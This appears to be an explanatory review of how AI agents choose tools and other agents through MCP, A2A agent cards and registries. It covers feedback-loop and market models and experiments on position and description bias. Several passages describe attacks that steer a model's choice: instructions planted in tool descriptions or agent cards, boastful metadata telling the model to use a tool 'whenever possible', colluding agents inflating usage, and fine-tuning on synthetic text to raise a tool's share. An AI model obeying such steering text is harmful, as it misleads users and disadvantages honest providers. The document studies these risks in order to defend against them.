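# Risks when AI agents choose other agents and tools in open ecosystems

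## How agents find and choose other agents and tools

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can act through software, for example by querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill. It acts by calling tools, which are outside programs or services that their publishers describe to it in text. It can also hand part of the task to another agent. An agent that splits up a task and chooses which tools or other agents to use is called an orchestrator. The person or organisation that publishes a tool or an agent is its provider.

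In the simplest arrangement, a developer chooses the tools. Someone building a booking assistant for a travel agency connects it to a handful of services after reading their documentation and testing them. The model still decides which service to call, but a person has vetted every option. In an open ecosystem, anyone can publish a tool or an agent, no single party governs them all, and the options can change between one task and the next. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal to internet engineers that does not have the force of a standard), distinguishes between learning about tools before a task begins, for instance from a local file, and querying a source during the task when a need arises. Querying during a task lets an agent meet needs that no developer foresaw, but the agent may then use a tool that nobody responsible for the agent has ever looked at.

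### The standards and the parts

Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. A provider runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. On request, the server returns a list with each tool's name, description and parameters. This self-description is the tool's metadata. The agent's software copies it into the model's context, the text the model processes before producing its next output. The model then responds with the name of a tool and the values to send to it.

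The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, covers delegation from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the receiving agent as opaque, meaning that the client delegating the task cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The client gets only a description of the agent, a task number and the states that the task passes through. The description comes in a machine-readable file called the agent card. A2A and MCP are often used in the same job, since an agent that accepts work over A2A may call MCP tools to do it.

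A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to gain an ability. A tool performs a single operation through a fixed interface, whereas a skill contains a procedure and may call several tools. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is a test of whether the skill fits the situation and the goal, π is the procedure, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. C matters most for selection. Unless the orchestrator supplies its own test, a skill's author also decides when it applies. Agents have good reason to fetch skills from others. In a benchmark the paper cites, skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

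Registries are public directories or marketplaces that list tools, skills or agents. According to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, the A2A specification has no standard registry interface, so each operator decides what to check and how to rank listings. Agentic Resource Discovery is one attempt to fill this gap. Under this draft, a web domain publishes a catalogue of the tools and agents it offers. According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, the draft addresses where to find the right capability, which one to use, and whether connecting to it is safe.

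Both protocols have spread, though unevenly. When MCP's current specification came out on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads include automated builds, so they measure use only loosely. Still, *Ungovernable By Definition* reports that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all adopted MCP when they each launched a platform for business agents in September. It also reports that neither protocol comes with a certification programme or any governance duty.

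A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. By November, version 1.0.1 was current and 1.1 was a release candidate. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it. However, an organisation can back a protocol without using it. Rijo, writing in November, reports that five of 22 AI firms used A2A, and *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counts only hundreds of public agent cards. Such counts miss private deployments. Even so, open choice among strangers' agents looks to be at an early stage, while agents already choose among tools on a large scale.

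### What an agent card contains

A provider publishes its agent card at a fixed path on its own web domain, where any client can fetch it. Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for the card, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) marks four of the 14 as free text, ordinary language that the orchestrator's model will process.

| Field | Required | Free text | Content |
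|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | yes | the agent's name |
| description | yes | yes | what the agent is for |
| supportedInterfaces | yes | no | network addresses and transport types, in order of preference |
| version | yes | no | version number of the agent |
| capabilities | yes | no | support for streaming and push notifications |
| defaultInputModes | yes | no | formats the agent accepts |
| defaultOutputModes | yes | no | formats the agent returns |
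| skills | yes | yes | each task on offer, with a description, tags and sample requests |
| provider | no | yes | the publishing organisation |
| documentationUrl | no | no | link to documentation |
| securitySchemes | no | no | available methods of authentication |
| securityRequirements | no | no | authentication that a client must supply |
| signatures | no | no | cryptographic signatures over the card |
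| iconUrl | no | no | link to an icon |

In a card, "skills" means a list of advertised tasks, not the packages of instructions described above. Ghumare tells builders that a routing agent consults this list to decide whether to send them work at all, and that its sample requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

The signatures field shows who published a card, but it can be mistaken for proof that the card's claims are true. A publisher can sign a card with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can then check that the card came from the key's owner and hasn't been altered since. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists signed cards among the features of version 1.0 and describes them as a means of verifying identity. If a flight-search agent's signed card claims that the agent covers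 every airline, the signature proves who made the claim, but the claim may still be false. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card from a legitimate publisher can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does, or text meant to steer the orchestrator.

Signing does help against an intruder who swaps the card on a provider's web server but lacks the signing key. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the specification allows unsigned cards and only recommends that clients verify any signature present. The intruder can therefore leave the signature out, and a client that does not require one will accept the card.

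### One trip in five steps

Suppose a traveller in Lisbon asks an agent to book a nonstop return flight to Copenhagen for under 300 euros. Five flight-search tools cover the same airlines, show the same prices and respond at the same speed, so any of them would serve equally well. The agent's choice does not affect the fare, but it matters a great deal to the five providers, because each earns a commission on bookings made through its tool. If the agent consistently prefers one tool, that preference cannot reflect the tool's quality, because all five are equivalent. Researchers call such a preference selection bias.

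The first step is discovery, in which the agent's software identifies the tools available to it. Perhaps the traveller connected one of them months ago and the other four turn up in a registry. The providers wrote the listings, the registry's operator decided what to admit and how search works, and the agent's developer decided which registries to query, so the traveller had no say in these decisions. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, one such registry validates each agent card against the A2A specification, accepts files of at most 10 kilobytes, and builds its keyword index from the card's skills field. The validation checks the card's form, and the index uses the provider's own wording, so a provider who wrote "plane tickets" may not appear in a search for "flights".

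The next step is to retrieve a shortlist, because a large catalogue may hold thousands of entries and their descriptions would not all fit in the model's context. *ARD Specification* makes search the starting point for the same reason. *AgentSelect* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this step for agents. Given a request Q, a ranking system computes a score s(Q, A) that estimates how useful each candidate A would be, then keeps the k candidates with the highest scores. The ranking system's operator controls the scoring formula, but providers control much of the information that goes into it.

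How much an agent's description of itself affects selection depends on what else the system knows. Shi and colleagues assembled 111,179 requests and a catalogue of 107,721 agents. They found that methods based on past popularity became fragile once most agents had almost no history, and that matching the request against the content of each agent's profile worked better. Their catalogue comes from benchmarks and synthetic combinations of models and tools, so its proportions may not match those of a live market. But if the finding carries over, self-description matters most where there is no track record to check it against. Agents are also hard to compare because platforms present capabilities, usage instructions and access conditions in inconsistent formats. *AgentSearchBench* (2026), a test of agent search, required a new common schema before agents could be compared.

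In the third step, the model chooses one tool from the shortlist. Suppose all five flight tools are on it. The model's context then contains the traveller's request, the developer's instructions, and the five tools' names, descriptions and parameter lists in some order. No person reviews the choice, and unless the developer has added ratings or test results, the model can judge the tools only by what the providers wrote and by associations from its training. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues observe that the A2A specification gives no binding guidance on how to judge whether an agent card is trustworthy, beyond checking that it fits the schema. They place the trust boundary at the point where text from an unknown provider enters the context, before that provider's agent has done anything.

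The order of the options also influences the agent's choice, and the agent's software or the registry usually sets that order. Since July 2026, MCP servers have returned their tool lists in a fixed order, which lets clients store the lists and reduces computation. This rule covers only each server's own list, so the client still decides how to order tools from different servers. If a model favours whichever tool comes first (position bias), a fixed order would give the same tool the advantage every time, whereas shuffling would spread the advantage across the tools.

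In the fourth step, invocation, the agent's software sends the chosen tool its parameters, here the route, the dates and the price limit, and perhaps a name and passport number for the booking. The agent controls what is sent, but the provider controls the response, which enters the model's context as more outside text. Over A2A the exchange can take longer, because the remote agent may pause a task to request more information or credentials. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon reports that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origins for a second person to check it.

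In the fifth step, the episode leaves a record. The agent may store a note that the tool worked, its operator has a log of the call, and the registry may raise the tool's usage count. These records cover only the tool the agent chose, not the four it passed over. The data of Shi and colleagues have the same gap. They contain 251,103 pairs of a request and a suitable agent, but no direct evidence of unsuitability. In training, Shi and colleagues follow the common convention of treating agents without a positive record for a request as negative examples. Applied to the flight tools, that convention would treat tools that were never tried as unsuitable, and the next shortlist would reflect this. This is a feedback loop, in which earlier choices change the signals that guide later ones.

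### When the recommendation goes to an agent

Recommender systems, the software behind shopping suggestions and music playlists, have ranked options for decades on the assumption that a person looks at the result. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that this assumption now fails for part of the field. An attractive layout doesn't help an agent, which needs structured attributes that it can check against constraints. The measure of success also changes from clicks to completion of the user's task. Sponsored placement loses much of its force when no person sees the page, so commercial pressure shifts to the data that the agent processes, where paid influence may be hard to tell from information about quality.

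How much a person can safely delegate depends, on their account, on three factors. The first is whether the user can state the preference in advance, as with "nonstop, under 500 dollars", or forms it only on seeing the options, as with a dress for a friend's wedding. The second is whether a machine can verify the outcome. An agent can check a battery's voltage but not whether a novel will move its reader. The third is how high the stakes are and how reversible a mistake is. Delegation works best when preferences are explicit, outcomes are verifiable and stakes are low, as in reordering printer paper. Planning a honeymoon meets none of these conditions.

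The scheme is a heuristic from a position paper. No experiment supports it, and the paper's own examples do not quite fit it. The paper rates choosing a family health-insurance plan as medium on preferences, medium on verifiability and high on stakes, yet rates its suitability for delegation as medium to high. Choosing what to watch for an evening has low stakes, but the paper rates it as hardly suitable for delegation. Stakes seem to affect these ratings less than the rule suggests.

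Applying the three factors to the Lisbon trip reveals a bigger difficulty, which is that a task can be highly delegable even when a decision within it is not. Booking the flight is easy to delegate because the traveller can state what they want and the agent can check the ticket against it. The agent has less to go on when it chooses a flight-search tool, since the traveller has expressed no preference among tools and probably has none. The agent can verify that a returned flight is nonstop and costs 280 euros, but not that the tool showed every flight it had. The stakes are also different, because a bad tool could misuse a passport number whatever the fare.

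*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes the same change in terms of what each party wants. The user has a goal that is often only partly stated, and the agent pursues a programmable proxy for it, so "a reliable laptop for work" may become the cheapest laptop with decent reviews. The platform wants sales and revenue. In Sun's notation, the agent combines the ranked lists R from several platforms into its own list, f({R}, g, h), where g is the explicit goal and h is what the agent knows of the user's behaviour across all those platforms. No single platform has h, so Sun expects platforms to try to reconstruct it from the goals that agents submit. Sun also expects some sellers to shape their metadata to get past an agent's checks.

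All of this depends on Sun's definition of an agent as an assistant that acts only for its user. Many agents will not fit that definition. A shopping assistant built by a marketplace also serves the marketplace's interest in sales, and even an independent agent runs on a model whose developer may also sell services.

### Four concerns

Safety here covers harm without an attacker. For example, an out-of-date description of a flight tool may lead the agent to book the wrong fare class, or two honest tools may together do damage that neither would do alone. Security covers harm by an attacker who tries to make the choice or its consequences go wrong, for example by planting an instruction to the model in a tool's description (a prompt injection). Attacks can be hard to distinguish from advertising. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count unsupported superlatives such as "industry-leading" as a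 form of manipulation, while Ghumare's advice to builders treats part of the card as sales text. Intent to deceive separates the two here, but an observer often cannot establish it from the text alone.

An agent's choices can be unfair to providers or to users. Providers have a complaint if one of five equal flight tools gets nearly all the bookings because of its name or its place in a list. Users have one if some of them systematically get worse or more expensive options than others who made the same request. The skewed choice among flight tools wrongs four providers but does not harm the traveller, at least until those providers leave the market. Personalisation means using what is known about the user, such as past trips, home address or income, to make the choice or carry it out. It can help the user, as when an agent remembers that a traveller uses a wheelchair. But it also raises a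 security problem if the data leak to a tool that did not need them (over-sharing), and a fairness problem if they tilt the choice in ways the user never sees.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these concerns, and each has limits. Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that a small head start for one tool grows or fades under stated assumptions, but real agents may not satisfy those assumptions. In a controlled experiment, they can shuffle the five flight tools or rewrite one description and measure the difference, which establishes a cause for the language models and prompts they tested. Simulated markets let sellers and other agents react to each other, so they can reveal effects that are not visible in any single choice, though these effects may depend on the rules the researchers wrote. Measurements of public registries show what providers have published and how much of it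 looks dangerous. However, a registry seldom shows what agents pick, and a listing that no agent picks may harm nobody. Incident reports can establish that something went wrong outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because they cover only the cases that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

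## Models of bias, imitation and concentration in repeated choice

Of two equally good flight-search tools, A may get 60% of the calls and B 40% only because A was at the top of a list last month. Whether this gap grows, lasts or fades depends on how strongly past choices influence new ones.

The simplest rule makes the chance of choosing A equal to A's current share, s. If A starts at 60% and each round has many calls, its share stays at 60% indefinitely, because nothing in the rule corrects an undeserved lead. With few calls, luck matters more. If agents go by the full record, and it shows six calls to A and four to B, each new call shifts the odds for the next one. A's share gradually settles at an unpredictable level, and B has about a one in four chance of finishing ahead. If the record instead showed 600 calls to A and 400 to B, a reversal would be next to impossible.

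If the chance of choosing A follows the square of its share s, A is chosen with probability s² / (s² + (1 − s)²). Popularity might count twice in this way if a registry ranks tools by use and the model also favours higher usage counts. The odds for A start at 3 to 2, and squaring them each round gives 9 to 4, then 81 to 16, then 6,561 to 256. A's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds, although A is no better than B. More generally, raising the odds to a fixed power each round widens the lead if the power is above one and narrows it if the power is below one.

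| Rule for the next choice | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the square root of the share | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Follows the share | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows the squared share | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | near 100% |
| Squared share, a fifth of choices random | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 89% |

Random choices reduce A's lead, but the lead disappears only when they make up half of all choices. If a fraction e of choices is random and d is A's lead over an even split, the long-run lead satisfies 4d² = 1 − 2e. For e = 0.2, d = 0.387, so A's long-run share is 89%. If one tool were worse, making half of all choices random would send it at least a quarter of all calls.

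These models assume that agents, or whoever ranks tools for them, respond to past use. A registry could test this by inflating the displayed usage counts of a few randomly chosen tools. If calls to those tools did not rise, or rose by a smaller proportion than the displayed counts, the runaway case would not apply to that registry.

### A published ranking inside the loop

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking system for agents, AgentRank-UC, whose selection rule contains such a loop. The chance that a caller picks agent j for a task of type k is proportional to

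(1 − ρ − γ) × popularity(j) + ρ × estimate(j, k) + γ × rank(j, k) + ε

Popularity is a fixed baseline. The estimate is the caller's own noisy guess at the agent's competence, the rank is a score that the marketplace publishes, and ε is a small allowance for exploration. The parameters ρ and γ weight the estimate and the rank.

The marketplace's rank creates a feedback loop. Callers report how many calls they made to each agent and how those calls went, and the marketplace computes two scores from the reports. The usage score x reflects who calls whom. The competence score y rises with success and quality and falls with delay, cost and risk. The published rank is proportional to x^p × y^(1−p), where p sets the balance between the two scores. However, the formula for y multiplies each outcome measure by the number of calls behind it, so if two agents perform equally well, the busier one scores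 higher on competence too. Its higher rank brings it more calls, which enter the next round of reports.

The effect can be calculated by hand for two equally good tools and callers who all behave alike. Each tool's score combines observed calls, with weight α, and an even baseline, so a lead of d in calls becomes a lead of αd in rank. Under the formula as written, a fraction γ × α of the lead carries over to the next round. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.85, that fraction is 0.425. Because it is below one, the lead cannot grow without limit, but the loop still multiplies any bias from the popularity term by about 1.7.

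The simulated callers instead apply the rule through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, with a "temperature" τ that sets how much small differences count. For small leads, the factor becomes γα / 2τ, which exceeds 1 when τ is below about 0.21. The same ranking can therefore damp or amplify an early lead, depending on the value of τ, which the published formula does not specify.

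Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that the scores have a unique solution for any given set of reports, and that repeated calculation converges on it. The proof covers only the calculation of the ranking, so it doesn't show that a market settles once callers act on that ranking. Their simulations, with 100 agents and three types of task, include callers who respond to the ranking, but the test of p used frozen reports to keep feedback out of the comparison.

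Another of their simulations suggests that the usage score is the easiest part to manipulate. A small clique of mediocre agents that called one another to inflate their usage obtained 14 to 17% of the total rank when only usage counted, 11 to 12% under the combined score, and 8 to 9% when only competence counted. Newcomers are guaranteed only a little visibility. With 100 agents, an even baseline and α at 0.85, the guaranteed usage score is 0.15%, compared with 1% if all agents had equal shares.

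### Claims that nobody can check

A competence score is only as reliable as the reports it is based on, and without reports an agent has only the providers' own descriptions. Suppose one flight tool covers 40 airlines and truthfully lists them, while a rival covering 25 writes "every airline". If the agent favours the larger claim and cannot test it, the first provider loses calls until it also writes "every airline". Each provider gains by exaggerating, whether or not the other does, and once both exaggerate, the descriptions no longer help anyone tell the tools apart.

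Once descriptions are unreliable, the quality of the tools also falls. Suppose each call earns 4 cents and costs 3 cents to serve for the broad tool and 1 cent for the narrow one. If both tools make the same claims and get the same number of calls, the broad tool, which is better, makes 1 cent per call and the narrow one makes 3. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account of this process in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot judge a car offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer less. In the extreme case, this continues until trade stops.

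The argument assumes that claims cost nothing to make and that quality stays hidden even after the purchase. The second assumption holds only for some properties of a tool. For example, an agent that keeps records will catch a provider that lies about fares, but not one that leaves out flights. Exaggeration should therefore be most common in claims about coverage, care with personal data and other properties that a single call doesn't reveal. The argument would be wrong about a given registry if the tools with the boldest descriptions also did best in independent tests of these properties, or if bold wording brought in no extra calls.

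Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest auditing 1 to 5% of callers' reports, and argue that even rare audits make systematic cheating unattractive. If a false report is worth g and an audit exposes it with probability a, lying is worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds g/a, which is 20 to 100 times the gain at these audit rates. Repeated lying is riskier, since at a 1% audit rate someone who files 100 false reports has a 63% chance of being audited at least once. But the penalties are lost rank and suspension, which do little to deter a provider that can return under a new name. The proposal therefore limits the influence of all new identities at first, which also holds back honest newcomers. The audits also cover only reports of past calls, so a tool can still attract its first calls with a false description.

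### A platform and sellers that learn separately

So far nobody has set out to profit from the agent's biases. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a market in which a platform and its sellers learn to do so without any agreement. Six sellers offer products with quality from 0.90 down to 0.20, at prices from 0.49 down to 0.32. The shopping agent is a formula, not a language model. It gives product i a utility of

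U(i) = 0.15 × quality(i) − 0.30 × price(i) + B(i)

where B(i) adds up the biases. A place among the top three adds 0.90 and the first place a further 0.40, making 1.30 in all. A badge such as "Top Pick" adds 1.20, and sellers can add more by polishing their descriptions, which works best in prominent positions. The chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U, so the bonus for first place multiplies its odds by about 3.7.

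The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids, and it earns half of what the winning seller pays for its bid. Sellers choose how much to bid and how much to polish their listings. Each party learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of what each action has earned and mostly repeating the best one. It sees only recent market averages. The platform learns that ranking by bids brings in money, and a seller of poor goods learns that a bid buys a position whose bonus far outweighs the difference in quality. Because each responds to its own income, they don't need an agreement, and investigators looking for one under competition law would not find it.

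Across 100 runs, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell 37.1%, from 0.303 to 0.191. The platform's revenue rose from zero to 0.027 per round and the worst seller's profit rose from 0.015 to 0.050, so the tacit partnership is between the platform and the weakest sellers. Sellers as a group lost 21.5% because they bid against each other, and the best seller lost 41%.

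Much of this follows from the parameters. Affonso puts the spread of utility due to quality and price at about 0.15, but the listed qualities and prices give a spread of only about 0.05, compared with 1.30 for position. The choices of an agent this insensitive to quality depend almost entirely on the ranking. With every bias removed, an agent using the same formula would choose almost at random and leave consumers with a surplus of about 0.14, which is less than they get when the platform and sellers exploit them. The "fair" baseline looks good because an honest platform steers a biased agent towards the best product. Affonso tests a higher relative weight on quality by shrinking the biases rather than by raising the quality weight itself, so the agent remains as bad at telling products apart as before.

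The platform's motive is also an assumption of the model. The platform earns only from bids, so it makes no money from an honest ranking. When Affonso gave it 10% of each sale as well, the loss to consumers fell to 14.3%, and at 15% it fell to 10.0%. According to the paper, real platforms typically take 10 to 30%.

The main claim is that joint learning does more than twice the harm of the two parties' separate effects added together. Consumers lost 27.0% when only the platform learned and gained 9.6% when only sellers learned, a net loss of 17.4%. But every bid is fixed at zero in the platform-only runs, so on the stated payoffs no action earns the platform anything. It has nothing to learn from, and the 27.0% cannot measure learned exploitation. The offered explanation for the gain in the seller-only runs is that better sellers can afford more polish, but polish is free in the model. A simpler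 explanation is that all six sellers polish to the maximum. Under an honest ranking, that gives a surplus of about 0.34, close to the reported 0.333, because polish counts most in first place and the best seller holds it.

The model still supports the claim that if agents follow list order much more than quality, whoever sets the order controls the outcome and can sell that control. The position bonuses have an empirical basis, including an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. The assumption that agents respond only weakly to quality has much less support. Evidence that agents reliably pick a clearly better product from the bottom of a list would undercut the model, as would evidence that a platform sold prominence without lowering the quality of what agents bought.

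### Many agents with one ranking

A different loss can arise even when nobody exploits anyone and the shared advice is better than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

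They prove that, under two conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm does best to adopt regardless of what its rival does, although both would do better if neither adopted it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm picking second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the private evaluators. At that accuracy, the firm picking second prefers its own ranking, because the shared one would leave it with the algorithm's second choice. The proof then raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm gains only slightly by switching to it. But when a firm that has switched picks first, it leaves its rival a weaker pool.

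A small example of the trap has three candidates, of whom only the best is worth hiring. Each wrongly ordered pair in a ranking multiplies that ranking's relative probability by 0.5 for the private evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. A private evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

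| This firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up at 43.7% instead of 44.2%, a small loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, selfish choices achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The proof splits the hires in the best arrangement into two groups. The first group is people whom other firms would already have taken under selfish choice, so their value is still in the total. The second group is still available, and a firm could do at least as well on average by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. The bound follows because one of the two groups must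 hold at least half of the value.

Neither result carries over directly to tools, because other employers can't hire a candidate who has taken a job, whereas one flight-search tool can serve a million agents at once. The argument applies when the chosen option is scarce, such as the last two seats at a low fare or a remote agent that takes one job at a time. When capacity is ample, the bigger concern is the more familiar one about monoculture, that agents with the same ranking all make the same mistake at once.

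The reassuring bound also requires that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to order them correctly as incorrectly, and selection bias may break this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as advice departs from the condition, and that the loss is unlimited if the departure is unlimited. Random errors in a shared model would satisfy the condition, but a shared preference for a familiar name over a better tool would not. How far this applies to agents depends on whether models from different developers make the same mistakes on the same shortlist, which experiments can measure. If their errors are largely independent, a market could standardise on a few models without losing much of the variety that protects it.

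## Experiments on which tools, sellers and agents a model prefers

Researchers can test whether different models make the same mistakes by giving each model the same shortlist and counting what it picks. In most of these experiments, the options are equivalent or differ only in ways that the researchers control, and nobody attacks the model.

### Five tools that do the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where programmers rent access to online tools. They assembled 10 groups of five tools that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. A language model removed tools that could not do their group's job, and the researchers checked the result by hand. They also wrote 100 requests per group with a model's help and discarded any that favoured one provider. They gave each request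 to each tested model five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

To measure bias, they compared each tool's share of the calls with an even split. If a group has K tools and tool i gets a share P(i), the bias is

½ × the sum over all tools of |P(i) − 1/K|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance from a uniform choice. Suppose five tools get 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the calls. An even split would give each 20%, so the gaps are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points. Half their sum is 40 points, a bias of 0.40, which means that 40% of the calls would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The formula halves the sum because each moved call narrows two gaps, one for the tool it leaves and one for the tool it goes to. With five tools, the highest possible bias is 0.8, when one tool gets every call. The same formula measures position bias when applied to places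 in the list instead of tools.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

The average understates how rigid the models are. Blankenstein and colleagues take it to mean that 30 to 40% of choices are out of place, but a model that always picked the same tool would average only 0.4. So would a model that always picked the first tool in the list. It would score 0.8 on position, but because the list rotates, its picks would be spread evenly over the five tools and its tool bias would be 0. Six of the seven models average close to 0.4. In most groups, they either kept choosing one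 tool or, when no tool stood out, relied on list order.

Five of the models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3) tended to favour and neglect the same tools. Their errors are therefore correlated, so a market that used all five would get less protection from the variety than the number of developers suggests. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, which makes its output more random, reduced its average bias only slightly, from about 0.35 to 0.285. Rewording the instructions changed which tools benefited but did not remove the bias.

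### Where the preferences come from

Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor of which tool a model chose, though not a strong one. Its correlation with a tool's share of calls was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, including age, length and promotional wording, explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

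Changing the metadata gave clearer answers. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, an average of 34% of Gemini's choices moved to a different tool. Replacing the favourite's description with random text moved 42% on average. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but made almost no difference in another. Scrambling both the descriptions and the parameter explanations pushed Gemini's choices further from an even split, so removing information did not make the model neutral.

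Some of the preference may come from training data. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text about one language-detection tool. The tool's share of calls in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the text and reached 12.8% by the end. A provider that filled the web with material about its tool might gain calls in the same way. However, the experiment covered only one small model and one tool, and even after the training the tool's share was below the 20% it would have had if calls were split evenly within the group.

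*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives another sign of built-in preferences. It gave six open models requests without a tool list, repeating each request ten times per model. On average, 61 to 78% of a model's answers to a request named the same tool. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a repeated name may just be the obvious name for a tool that does the job.

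### Filtering first, then drawing at random

To reduce this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that can handle the request, then having the software pick one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, average bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. An unbiased chooser would still score about 0.04 by chance over 500 picks, so a little real bias probably remains.

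The filter is a likely source. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools it let through could do the job, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. When exactly two of the eight were suitable, it found only one of them 46% of the time, leaving a single candidate in the draw. If the filter keeps missing the same tool, that tool's provider never reaches the draw, however fair the draw is. A malicious tool that gets through the filter also has the same chance of being drawn as a legitimate one.

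### Descriptions that promote a tool

Promotional words hardly predicted choice among the RapidAPI tools, but direct sales language had a very large effect when researchers added it to a tool's description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with the one tool it needed, and added a copy of that tool. They then edited the copy's description and presented the pair in both orders. A model could call both tools, and the table gives the number of correct uses of the edited copy for each correct use of the original.

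| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective and asks for use "whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims to be actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Examples of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six changes of these kinds together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

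The two findings are consistent if models respond more to a claim of superiority or an instruction to use the tool than to a generally positive tone. Ordinary listings may rarely contain such an instruction, in which case a survey of existing tools would miss its effect. In a wider comparison of ten models, Faghih and colleagues found that o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was the most susceptible. It used the boastful copy correctly in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. The added claims had no basis in the tools' behaviour, but they were ordinary sales talk, milder than the deceptive metadata an attacker would write.

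The size of a claimed user base made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 favoured a tool with 10,000 claimed users over a copy with an unedited description by 1.25 to 1, and a tool with 10 million by 1.27 to 1. List order mattered far more. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

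A provider gains from such wording only while its rivals don't use it, which matches the earlier argument about exaggeration. Across the ten models, a tool with the boast alone got 36.8% correct use, compared with 38.3% for a rival with the boast and the other additions. Faghih and colleagues conclude that training models to resist particular phrases will not be enough, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how tools have performed for others. These records would provide evidence that descriptions lack, but would also create a feedback loop that can preserve an early lead.

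### Do newer models behave the same way?

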